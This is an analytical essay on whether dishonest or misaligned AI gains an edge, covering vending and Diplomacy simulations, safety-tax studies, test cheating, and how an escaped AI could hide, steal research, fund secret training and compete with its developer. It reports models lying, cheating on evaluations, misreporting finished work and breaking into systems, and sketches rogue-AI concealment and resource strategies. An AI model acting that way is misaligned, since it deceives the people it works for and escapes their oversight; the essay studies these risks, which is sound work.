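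Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and a third model, Kimi K3, with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Sol won after being the first to undercut the agreed price, but it finished only about 6% ahead of Opus 5, which had matched its price in response. In an earlier Arena contest, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without lying to suppliers or refusing refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), even though Opus 4.7 earns about 45% more when each plays alone.

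Some unscrupulous models still do badly. Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to Distill Intelligence, even though Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came only twelfth, for reasons that have little to do with ethics. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it suspected that it was in a test and treated suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints as traps. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

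Poor results may lead agents to misbehave. In Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues' *Claude Coke* (2026), AI agents ran small businesses that often went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often. Many of the available ways to recover were harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. If failing agents cheat more, simply comparing profits will make cheating look less rewarding than it is. An agent that would have gone bankrupt might survive by fraud and still earn less than an honest competitor that never got into trouble.

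Vending-Bench should favour dishonest models, because it has hardly any penalties. In the July game, management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never acted. Even so, the gains traceable to a particular lie are savings of tens of per cent on one kind of cost, and the strongest honest model beat every model that lied. But the simulation allows only petty crimes, and people who expect a ruthless AI to win usually have larger ones in mind, such as stealing a bank's money, poisoning a rival or threatening a city.

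### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy rewards treachery more openly. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and whoever captures 18 wins. They start roughly equal, so they need allies to get ahead, but only one can win. The rules let players promise anything and don't require them to keep their word.

A 2022 study by János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind came closer to the ideal experiment than any of the vending games. It let AI players of similar skill agree on joint plans. Players who could make agreements did better than players who could not, but a player who broke agreements gained an advantage over those who kept them. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers made the other players punish anyone who broke an agreement, so the gain from breaking agreements depended mainly on how the other players responded.

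The most famous AI to play the full game, with conversation, is Meta's Cicero, which Meta's researchers said they had trained to be largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) cites game transcripts in which Cicero made commitments it never intended to keep and attacked allies once they were no longer useful. In one of these games, Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, but that doesn't show that it won by lying.

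*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by contrast, suggests that Cicero won more through its skill at placing and moving armies than through deception. The researchers ran about two dozen games between Cicero and human players and translated the messages into a form that a computer could compare with each player's moves, to identify who had persuaded or deceived whom. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. A weaker player equally ready to betray its allies would probably have lost.

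General-purpose language models also break many of their promises when they play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found average rates from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, with no clear relationship to model size. The study describes Kimi K2 as the more competitive of the two, which fits the idea that betrayal helps a player win. But a model can also break a promise because it forgot the promise or misread the map, so the rates include mistakes as well as dishonesty.

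*Should I Trust You?* (2025) stresses that deception in the game Diplomacy works only if the victim fails to notice it. The paper describes a detector, built from part of Cicero, that estimates what a proposed deal would be worth to each side and flags deals that are likely to be traps. The skill that helps an AI plan a betrayal can therefore also help someone else spot it. A misaligned AI would gain less from lying to people who had an equally capable AI to check its offers.

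### What safety training costs

Researchers can measure how safety training affects a model's reasoning by testing the model before and after training it to refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the *safety tax* as J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards. If performance has not fallen, the safety tax is zero.

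Safety training can cause a large drop in a model's reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) took models already trained to reason step by step and trained them further on one of two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests outright, cut average accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.16 points in one model and 14.64 in another. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but left the models less safe than DirectRefusal did.

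Later work suggests that much of this loss comes from training on safety examples that differ in style from the model's own writing. These examples usually come from human writers or another AI. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether this mismatch causes the loss by rewriting the examples to resemble what the model itself would produce. Compared with training on the original examples, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the DirectRefusal set and 21.2% for another set, and the models remained about as safe. Reasoning also suffered more when the mismatch was larger.

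The alignment tax, the loss of ability caused by alignment training, has not disappeared entirely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Averaging the trained model with the original recovered much of the loss, but a slight drawback remained. *SAVeR²* is designed to avoid the tax by choosing safety examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check.

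If alignment makes an AI even slightly less accurate, the AI could lose a good deal of its output on long projects. When a model's chance of getting each step right falls from 99% to 98%, its chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake falls from 37% to 13%. But the AI's owners could recover part of the lost output by checking its work and repeating the steps that fail.

These studies also measure only part of the difference between a scrupulous agent and an unscrupulous one. Safety training can reduce a model's skill, for example at mathematics, and better training methods can remove that loss. But an aligned AI will always have to forgo some opportunities that it has the skill to take, such as writing a perfect forgery.

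The latest models give some reason to think that restraint and ability can improve together. In July 2026, models from OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra might have been more capable without whatever kept it within its authorised target, but if so, the loss was smaller than the gain from one generation of progress.

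### Cheating on tests

In 2026, one evaluation produced a much larger apparent gain from breaking rules. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a model more than a hundred programming tasks. Each takes a person between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then estimates the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that the model completes half the time.

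When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its draft answers that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR arrived at three very different results, depending on how it treated these attempts:

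| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It completes three honestly, gets correct results on five by cheating, and fails the other two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the testers leave out the cheated tasks. The model's time horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule and above 20 hours under the other two. Cheating is most common on the longest and hardest tasks, which influence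 the estimate most.

The ratio of 270 to 11.3, about 24, does not measure how much an agent gains by cheating. Someone who steals the answers to a medical exam gets a better mark and perhaps a job, but is no better at treating patients. A customer who asks for a working program and gets one that only fools the tests still doesn't have a working program. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of Sol's ability. The lowest may well be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. To find out, testers would have to block the cheating and let the model try again.

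A higher score can still bring an AI influence if people reward scores. An AI that seems to finish every job may get harder jobs, more hardware and less supervision. That gain lasts until somebody depends on an ability the AI doesn't have. Until then, a misaligned AI that wanted access more than it wanted to do good work could benefit greatly from cheating.

Other tests suggest that cheating is very common when tasks are hard. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one especially hard programming task. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs across METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at a well-known programming benchmark. Rogero notes that the auditor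 judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts.

Stronger models don't consistently cheat more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, which allow models to attack some systems but not others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, but that the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with ability. AISI concludes that how developers train a model strongly affects its behaviour. Rogero surveyed other studies and found that more capable models cheated less in one and more in others. If willingness to cheat came automatically with intelligence, these studies should have found cheating rise steadily with ability.

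### Misalignment that makes an AI less useful

Cheating often harms the cheat's own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports from first-hand use that, on long, difficult projects, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 oversold their results, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. The essay calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the AI tries to look successful, possibly at the expense of actually doing well. It attributes the habit mainly to training that rewards whatever impresses a grader. 80,000 Hours reports that testers measured something similar in a newer model, GPT-5.5, which lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

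The habit also misleads AIs that work together. In the author's experience, reviewers running on the same model often believed the exaggerated reports, and runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A misaligned AI with this habit would need more ability than an honest one to do the same amount of useful work. If it escaped and ran a thousand copies of itself, those copies might mislead one another about how their research or robberies were going, and so get less done.

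This handicap applies to AIs that want to appear successful. An AI with a long-term plan to gain power would have good reason to report accurately to its own copies and lie only to humans. According to the essay, the behaviour its author saw does not look like a coherent plan or deliberate sabotage. The author gives about a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on tasks like their own, but expects something similar to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

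Experiments that make a model misaligned on purpose also let us compare a model with its twin. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The training sometimes did wider damage. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues noted that only 67% of the answers from an earlier open model trained this way were coherent.

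That damage was avoidable. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on other narrow sets of examples, such as bad medical advice, and produced broadly misaligned models whose answers were coherent 99% of the time. A coherent answer can still be poor, so the result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. But it counts against the hope that bad goals by themselves would make an AI too incoherent to be dangerous. It also fits the orthogonality thesis, according to which an AI's goals can change without making it more or less skilled.

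### Selfish people, detection and lost trust

Human careers last much longer than any of these simulations, so other people have more time to react. In a 2020 *PNAS* paper, Cameron Anderson and colleagues asked whether selfish, combative and manipulative people gain more power at work. They measured students' personalities before the students began their careers and, about 14 years later, measured how much power each had. This order matters because a survey of current bosses could not show whether selfishness had helped them gain power or had resulted from it.

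The disagreeable students had gained no more power than the others. One of the paper's two studies also examined how they behaved at work. They were more aggressive and domineering, which helped them, but they lost that advantage by being less generous and doing less for their colleagues.

The comparison with AI has limits. Most of these people presumably stayed within the law, and an average over ordinary careers is weak evidence about the rare person who seizes a country. An AI might also copy the domineering behaviour that helps and fake the generosity, though faking it for 14 years would mean actually doing many favours, which takes about as much effort as being generous.

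Whether an agent profits from dishonesty depends largely on how easily it can replace the people it cheats. Suppose an honest trader earns $100 a month from a customer, while a dishonest one earns $130 but has a 5% chance each month of being caught and losing the customer permanently. Over five years, the honest trader earns $6,000 and the dishonest one about $2,500 on average. But if the dishonest trader can replace a lost customer within a month, it averages about $124 a month, more than the honest trader. Vending-Bench resembles the second case, because a model can always write to another supplier.

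An AI can invent new names and write to thousands of strangers at once, so it may never run out of victims. But if people discover that one copy of a model is treacherous, they have reason to distrust every other copy. Repeated lying is also risky, since an agent with a 5% chance of discovery each time will more likely than not have been caught by its fourteenth lie. Detection is imperfect, though. AISI found that models often failed to admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. But one model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, during a test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve.

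An escaped AI has less to lose than an ordinary criminal. People who recognise it will try to shut it down however honestly it has behaved, so the threat of punishment gives it little reason to avoid further crimes. But for the same reason, it cannot build trust in its own name. Even if it paid its bills and kept its promises, it would have to hide what it was from its business partners, and it could lose them all if they found out.

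## Can an AI with little computing power keep up in AI research?

A newly escaped AI is as skilled as the copy its developer still runs, because both have the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer then starts work on a successor. Unless the escaped AI improves at a similar pace, it will soon face opponents with more skill as well as more resources.

### What AI research uses up

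Researchers improve AI by thinking of changes, testing them in experiments, and using the ones that work in a large training run. A run begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and continues with *reinforcement learning*, in which it practises tasks such as programming and gets rewards for success. Experiments use most of the computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing power for research and development, with only a minority going to the final training runs of models it released.

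When AIs do the research, having fewer chips means having fewer researchers, whereas a company with human researchers could lose most of its chips and keep its whole research staff. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes a scenario in which 10,000 AI researchers each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time human researchers could read. A rogue AI with a thousandth of the compute could run only ten such researchers, and they would have only a thousandth of the hardware for their experiments.

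Developers are already moving towards this kind of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

### How far behind a small rogue would fall

A simple model of research is:

progress per year = A × I^λ

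Here, I is the research input, which combines labour with compute for experiments. A is research productivity, and the exponent λ describes how progress responds to extra input. λ is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines labour and compute into a single measure of research input, using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, if a company with human researchers lost 99.9% of its compute, its research input would fall about 22-fold. If its researchers were AIs, labour and compute would both fall a thousandfold, and so would its research input.

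Suppose that a rogue AI has a thousandth of its developer's research input and the same productivity, and that λ is 0.5. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so the rogue would need about 32 years to make the progress that its developer makes in one. The result depends heavily on λ:

| Power (λ) | How many times more slowly the rogue progresses |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 126 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

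These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has precisely measured the exponent for AI research, and Greenblatt's formula, as written, implies an exponent of 1. A thousandfold gap is also towards the low end of Xu and Shulman's range for Alpha's lead over Alice.

Matching its developer's pace would keep the rogue AI from falling further behind, without letting it catch up. If research progress scales with computing power to the power of 0.5, the rogue would need 32 times the research productivity to do this, which means getting 32 times as much progress from the same chips. If it improved by making better use of each chip instead, every chip would have to do the work of a thousand.

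The gap would otherwise widen quickly. According to an estimate that Lermen cites, the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At 1/32 of that pace, the rogue would take about 21 years to halve it once. After two years, the developer's methods would be eight times as efficient as at the start, while the rogue's would be about 7% more efficient. The developer's thousandfold advantage in hardware would then amount to an advantage of about 7,500-fold in effective compute.

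The developer would probably have bought more hardware as well. Lermen cites another estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. That revenue pays for more chips, which help build products that bring in more revenue.

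The model omits two things that help whoever is behind. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the developer's next discovery will usually be harder than the rogue AI's. The rogue AI can also copy what others discover.

### Whether software can improve itself on fixed hardware

Some researchers expect a *software-only acceleration*, in which AIs write better AI software without any new chips, and each version is better at writing the next. In Lermen's simplest model, the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability C, so dC/dt = kC and capability grows exponentially. This assumes that the AIs can get around slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware and ideas that become harder to find. Lermen notes that critics such as Thorstad think these obstacles could prevent explosive growth.

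Much of the debate is about how quickly ideas become harder to find. Researchers measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, because better software also provides more AI labour. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At 0.8, each takes about 19% more time, so progress slows.

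Forethought, a research organisation, thinks r is probably above 1. Its report *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that AI would compress three years of progress into less than one. Epoch AI's earlier estimates, in *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), were above 1 for computer vision but below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. None of this research directly measured AIs doing AI research.

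The other disagreement is about whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. A standard formula for this is:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour and C is compute for experiments, each as a multiple of its present level, and Y is the amount of research they produce. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √L × √C, so with compute held at its present level, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times as much research, and there is no upper limit. If ρ is negative, holding compute at its present level limits the pace of research, however much labour is added. The limit is 2 times the present pace when ρ is −1, about 6 times when it is −0.4, and 32 times when it is −0.2.

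In another piece for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that ρ is probably close to 0 and that a shortage of compute would matter only late in the acceleration. Researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better, and use more efficient software to fit more of them onto the same chips. He also pointed out that companies can run fewer experiments at the scale of their best models than they once could, and that this has not slowed progress.

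Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI were more sceptical in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They thought research depends on experiments and data as well as reasoning, so automating the reasoning alone would soon run into limits. The available data does not settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One of their analyses suggested that labour could easily replace compute, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments, suggested that it could hardly do so.

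A small rogue AI would struggle to keep up whether or not thinking can replace experiments. If experiments set a strict limit, the rogue can run very few of them. If thinking can replace them, the developer can still do a thousand times as much of it. Even if both started with the same software, a software-only acceleration that took the developer one year would take the rogue about 32 years, assuming research speed scales with computing power raised to the power of 0.5.

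The rogue might still find an important insight that its developer had missed. It would then have to keep the insight secret and use it before anyone else found it. But an organisation that runs a thousand times as many experiments has many more chances to find such an insight first.

### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of AI's effect on AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on unreleased models, staffing and training compute. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed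 about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is weak evidence against a low ceiling on what extra AI labour can achieve, but a twofold acceleration is too small to rule out a ceiling of six times or more.

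A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the software. If only the software side speeds up, it has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Software improvements need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
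3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge their own productivity. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which helps more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

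Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. According to a comment on Kwa's post, if coding once took half of researchers' time and the other half of their work were a strict bottleneck, they could use at most twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, either the bottleneck is not strict or much of the extra code is worth little.

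Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, separate from the compute it uses to train its main models. Counting this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. On this account, the gains depend on adding labour and hardware together, which a small rogue AI, unlike a large developer, cannot do.

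The acceleration may also have an older cause. Growth in Epoch AI's index of capability sped up by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this earlier change was a doubling of OpenAI's pace, and that Anthropic's pace doubled in a similar way in late 2025. If both doublings came from the same training method, AI assistance need not have caused either. It would also mean that Anthropic, one of the world's best-funded AI companies, needed more than a year to get the full benefit of a rival's method, so a rogue AI that relied on copying could face similar delays.

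Even the older acceleration did not appear on every test. Epoch AI found none on a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. A rogue AI limited to a few attempts at each task might therefore benefit less from recent progress than the headline figures indicate.

The acceleration mainly helps large developers. A rogue AI running a copy of Claude would have the same skill at research, but it would get a tenfold increase in labour only if it had enough chips. It could still gain a great deal from knowing what the developer had learned. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

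### What OpenAI's loss record adds

OpenAI has published results for 13 of its models on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. A lower loss is better. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

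If the cause is more efficient training, a small rogue could benefit once it knew the methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that efficiency, more than quantity of compute, seems to account for much of the acceleration in AI research. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, on hardware that had grown in the meantime. If so, part of the sudden fall came from chips that a rogue would not have, and the pace may not last.

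Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

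A rogue AI carries the results of its developer's pretraining in its own weights, so it could try to improve itself through reinforcement learning without repeating pretraining. However, reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many tasks, and every attempt uses compute.

### Falling costs

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance is falling fast enough to help almost anyone. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

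At that rate, costs fall a thousandfold in about two years and eight months. A rogue AI with a thousandth of its developer's budget could then run as much AI of a given quality as the developer could at the start. If a certain level of ability is enough to design a dangerous weapon, small agents will eventually be able to afford AI that capable, whether or not they catch up with the leaders.

But the developer also gets more for its money. If costs fall equally for everyone, the developer can still run a thousand times as much AI as the rogue, and it also has newer models that the rogue may not be able to get. Falling costs favour a small attacker only where some fixed level of ability is enough to cause harm. Where two sides compete for the same computers, customers or territory, their relative resources matter more.

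The price of answering test questions is also a poor guide to the cost of research. A developer can train a small, cheap model to do well on a familiar test even if the model is much worse at unfamiliar work. That price also excludes the cost of the experiments needed to discover how to build the model.

An AI with little computing power may gain less from some improvements even when it knows about them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help larger models more. The largest was the move to the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models. Progress for small models had been much slower than earlier estimates suggested, so a method that cuts the computing power a developer needs by 90% might save a rogue AI a far smaller share.

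### Copying, downloading and stealing

Copying an improvement takes much less computing power than discovering it. A company may test a thousand ideas to find ten that work, but a description of the ten could fit on a few pages. Suppose a rogue AI learned of every improvement six months after its developer made it. Given the eight-month halving time, the AI's methods would always be about 1.7 times less efficient than the developer's. If the AI relied only on its own research, its methods would be about 7.5 times less efficient after two years and would keep falling behind.

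Published papers are the safest source, because nobody would notice one more reader among millions. But companies keep many of their best methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions show.

*Open-weight* models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, offer more than a paper does. The rogue would get a trained model that it lacked the computing power to produce itself, and could build on it straight away. But the model would not share the rogue's goals, and retraining it to do so might be as hard for the rogue as aligning the rogue was for its developer. If the rogue cared about those goals, it might hesitate to hand its work over to a successor it did not trust.

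Stealing could give the rogue the newest methods, or even the weights of the developer's next model, and a single theft could save it years of its own experiments. A lack of scruples would be a real advantage here, since an aligned AI at a law-abiding company would refuse to break into a competitor's systems. But a criminal gang with an obedient AI could steal the same files. Each break-in also risks revealing that the rogue exists, and the developer can change its defences after the first one.

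A rogue AI that only copied its developer's research would stay behind its developer. To get ahead, it would have to combine what it copied with its own discoveries and keep those discoveries secret. Secrecy would help the rogue, because a company that publishes papers and sells access to its models reveals far more than an AI in hiding does. But the rogue's lack of compute would still limit how many discoveries it could make.

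### Hiding while improving

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that an escaped AI has three conflicting tasks. It must hide from humans and other AIs, improve itself to gain an advantage over its rivals, and accumulate money, allies and hardware. Large training runs could expose it. Gathering resources would also make it more visible and distract it from research. The AI could alternate between the three tasks, but its competitors would keep improving while it waited. The post compares a rogue AI to a start-up that must also hide its owners and final goals.

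A reader replied that secret training runs are not hard to arrange, since companies such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had revealed nothing about theirs. The post's author accepted the point but noted that the firms supplying data centres presumably know who their customers are.

The two companies hid the details of their training, but their founders and investors were public knowledge, so a supplier had no reason to be suspicious of them. A rogue AI would have to invent a customer that could pass the same checks. It might do this by recruiting people to run a fake start-up, and the training could then take place in an ordinary data centre without attracting attention. How much hardware it could get this way depends more on money and law enforcement than on research.

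The three tasks therefore compete for resources, but doing one doesn't rule out the others. If hiding and earning took two-thirds of the rogue's compute, its research input would fall from a thousandth of the developer's to a three-thousandth. At a power of 0.5, it would then progress about 55 times more slowly than the developer, instead of 32 times. Most of its disadvantage would still come from starting with so little compute.

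Hiding may hurt the rogue more than this if it has to scatter its chips. Ten AI researchers can work in different places and exchange short messages. But chips training a single large model have to exchange enormous amounts of data, so training usually goes much faster when the chips are in one building with fast connections. A rogue that spread out its chips to survive a raid could keep thinking and planning, but would find it harder to train a better successor.

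## How quickly could an escaped AI acquire money and computing power?

An escaped AI's slower research would matter less if the AI could soon get more hardware. Xu and Shulman assume that the developer starts with 100 to 1,000,000 times the AI's resources. How long the AI would take to catch up depends less on the size of that gap than on the difference between their growth rates.

### Thirteen years or two centuries

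Xu and Shulman compare the escaped AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They write that catching up would take 13 years even if unethical business practices doubled the employee's yearly growth rate. That is correct only if the employee's money doubles every year relative to the fund's, since it takes about 13 doublings to grow ten-thousandfold.

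A commenter called Hoagy read the same sentence as a return of 10% a year against the fund's 5%. The employee then gains on the fund by less than 5% a year, and the time to draw level is:

t = ln(10,000) / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 198 years

Hoagy's own answer was 189 years, because he used ln(1.05) as an approximation for the bottom of the fraction. The same formula gives the times for other gaps and growth rates:

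| Developer's initial lead | AI earns 10% a year, developer 5% | AI doubles its relative size every year | AI doubles its relative size every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 99 years | 7 years | 7 weeks |
| 10,000 times | 198 years | 13 years | 13 weeks |
| 1,000,000 times | 297 years | 20 years | 20 weeks |

At a given growth rate, an escaped AI would need only three times as long to close a millionfold gap in resources as a hundredfold one. The growth rate matters more, because it can change the time needed from centuries to months.

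No ordinary investment doubles every week, but Hoagy pointed out that a firm can also grow by attracting other people's money. BlackRock and the other large fund managers came to control trillions of dollars with fairly small advantages in price and no special strategy. An AI might do the same through a company that seemed to have human owners, though clients can ask for their money back. Theft is another way to grow without waiting for returns, as Hobson stressed in his objection to counting resources.

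The developer would probably also be growing much faster than a hedge fund. The leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, so an escaped AI would have had to grow more than ninefold that year to double its size relative to theirs.

### The AI as stolen property

Xu and Shulman think the escaped AI is wealthier than its bank balance suggests. Most of a hedge fund's value comes from its ability to beat the market, which depends on its trading strategies as well as its money. An employee who knows those strategies could sell them to a competitor, and may in effect hold closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than 0.01%. Alice, the escaped AI in their story, similarly has its own weights, which cost its developer, Alpha, a trillion dollars to produce. A rival company, Beta, might pay a great deal for them.

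Their estimate of the price has three steps:

1. A monopoly on Alice's abilities is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion.
2. Beta's arrival starts a price war that halves the available profits, leaving $500 billion to $1.5 trillion.
3. Beta expects to win between 10% and 50% of the market, so the weights are worth $50 billion to $750 billion to Beta.

Xu and Shulman give the range as $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The upper figure doesn't follow from their assumptions, because it is the value of the whole market after the price war rather than Beta's half of it. The correction makes little difference to their argument, since even $50 billion is a twentieth of what Alpha spent, a far smaller gap than the ones in the table.

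They then argue that the market for AIs like Alice would be enormous. If investors see that AI will soon produce most of the world's output, they will keep investing in training it until returns fall to perhaps three times the investment instead of thirty. Xu and Shulman quote Paul Christiano's reasoning that if anyone could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone else would already have spent half as much, six months earlier, on an AI that could only transform the economy, and collected six months of huge profits. The market for AIs like Alice would then make up a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and Alice would be worth a share of it.

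### What a buyer would really pay

Price competition could reduce the value of the weights much further. Ben Pace, another commenter, noted that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production, so a second seller may destroy much more than half of the profits. Mark Xu agreed that this was possible in theory, and that one more copy of software costs very little to produce. He had looked briefly for data on what happens when monopolies end but found none. If competition destroyed 90% of the profits, the weights would be worth $10 billion to $150 billion to Beta. If it destroyed 99%, they would be worth $1 billion to $15 billion.

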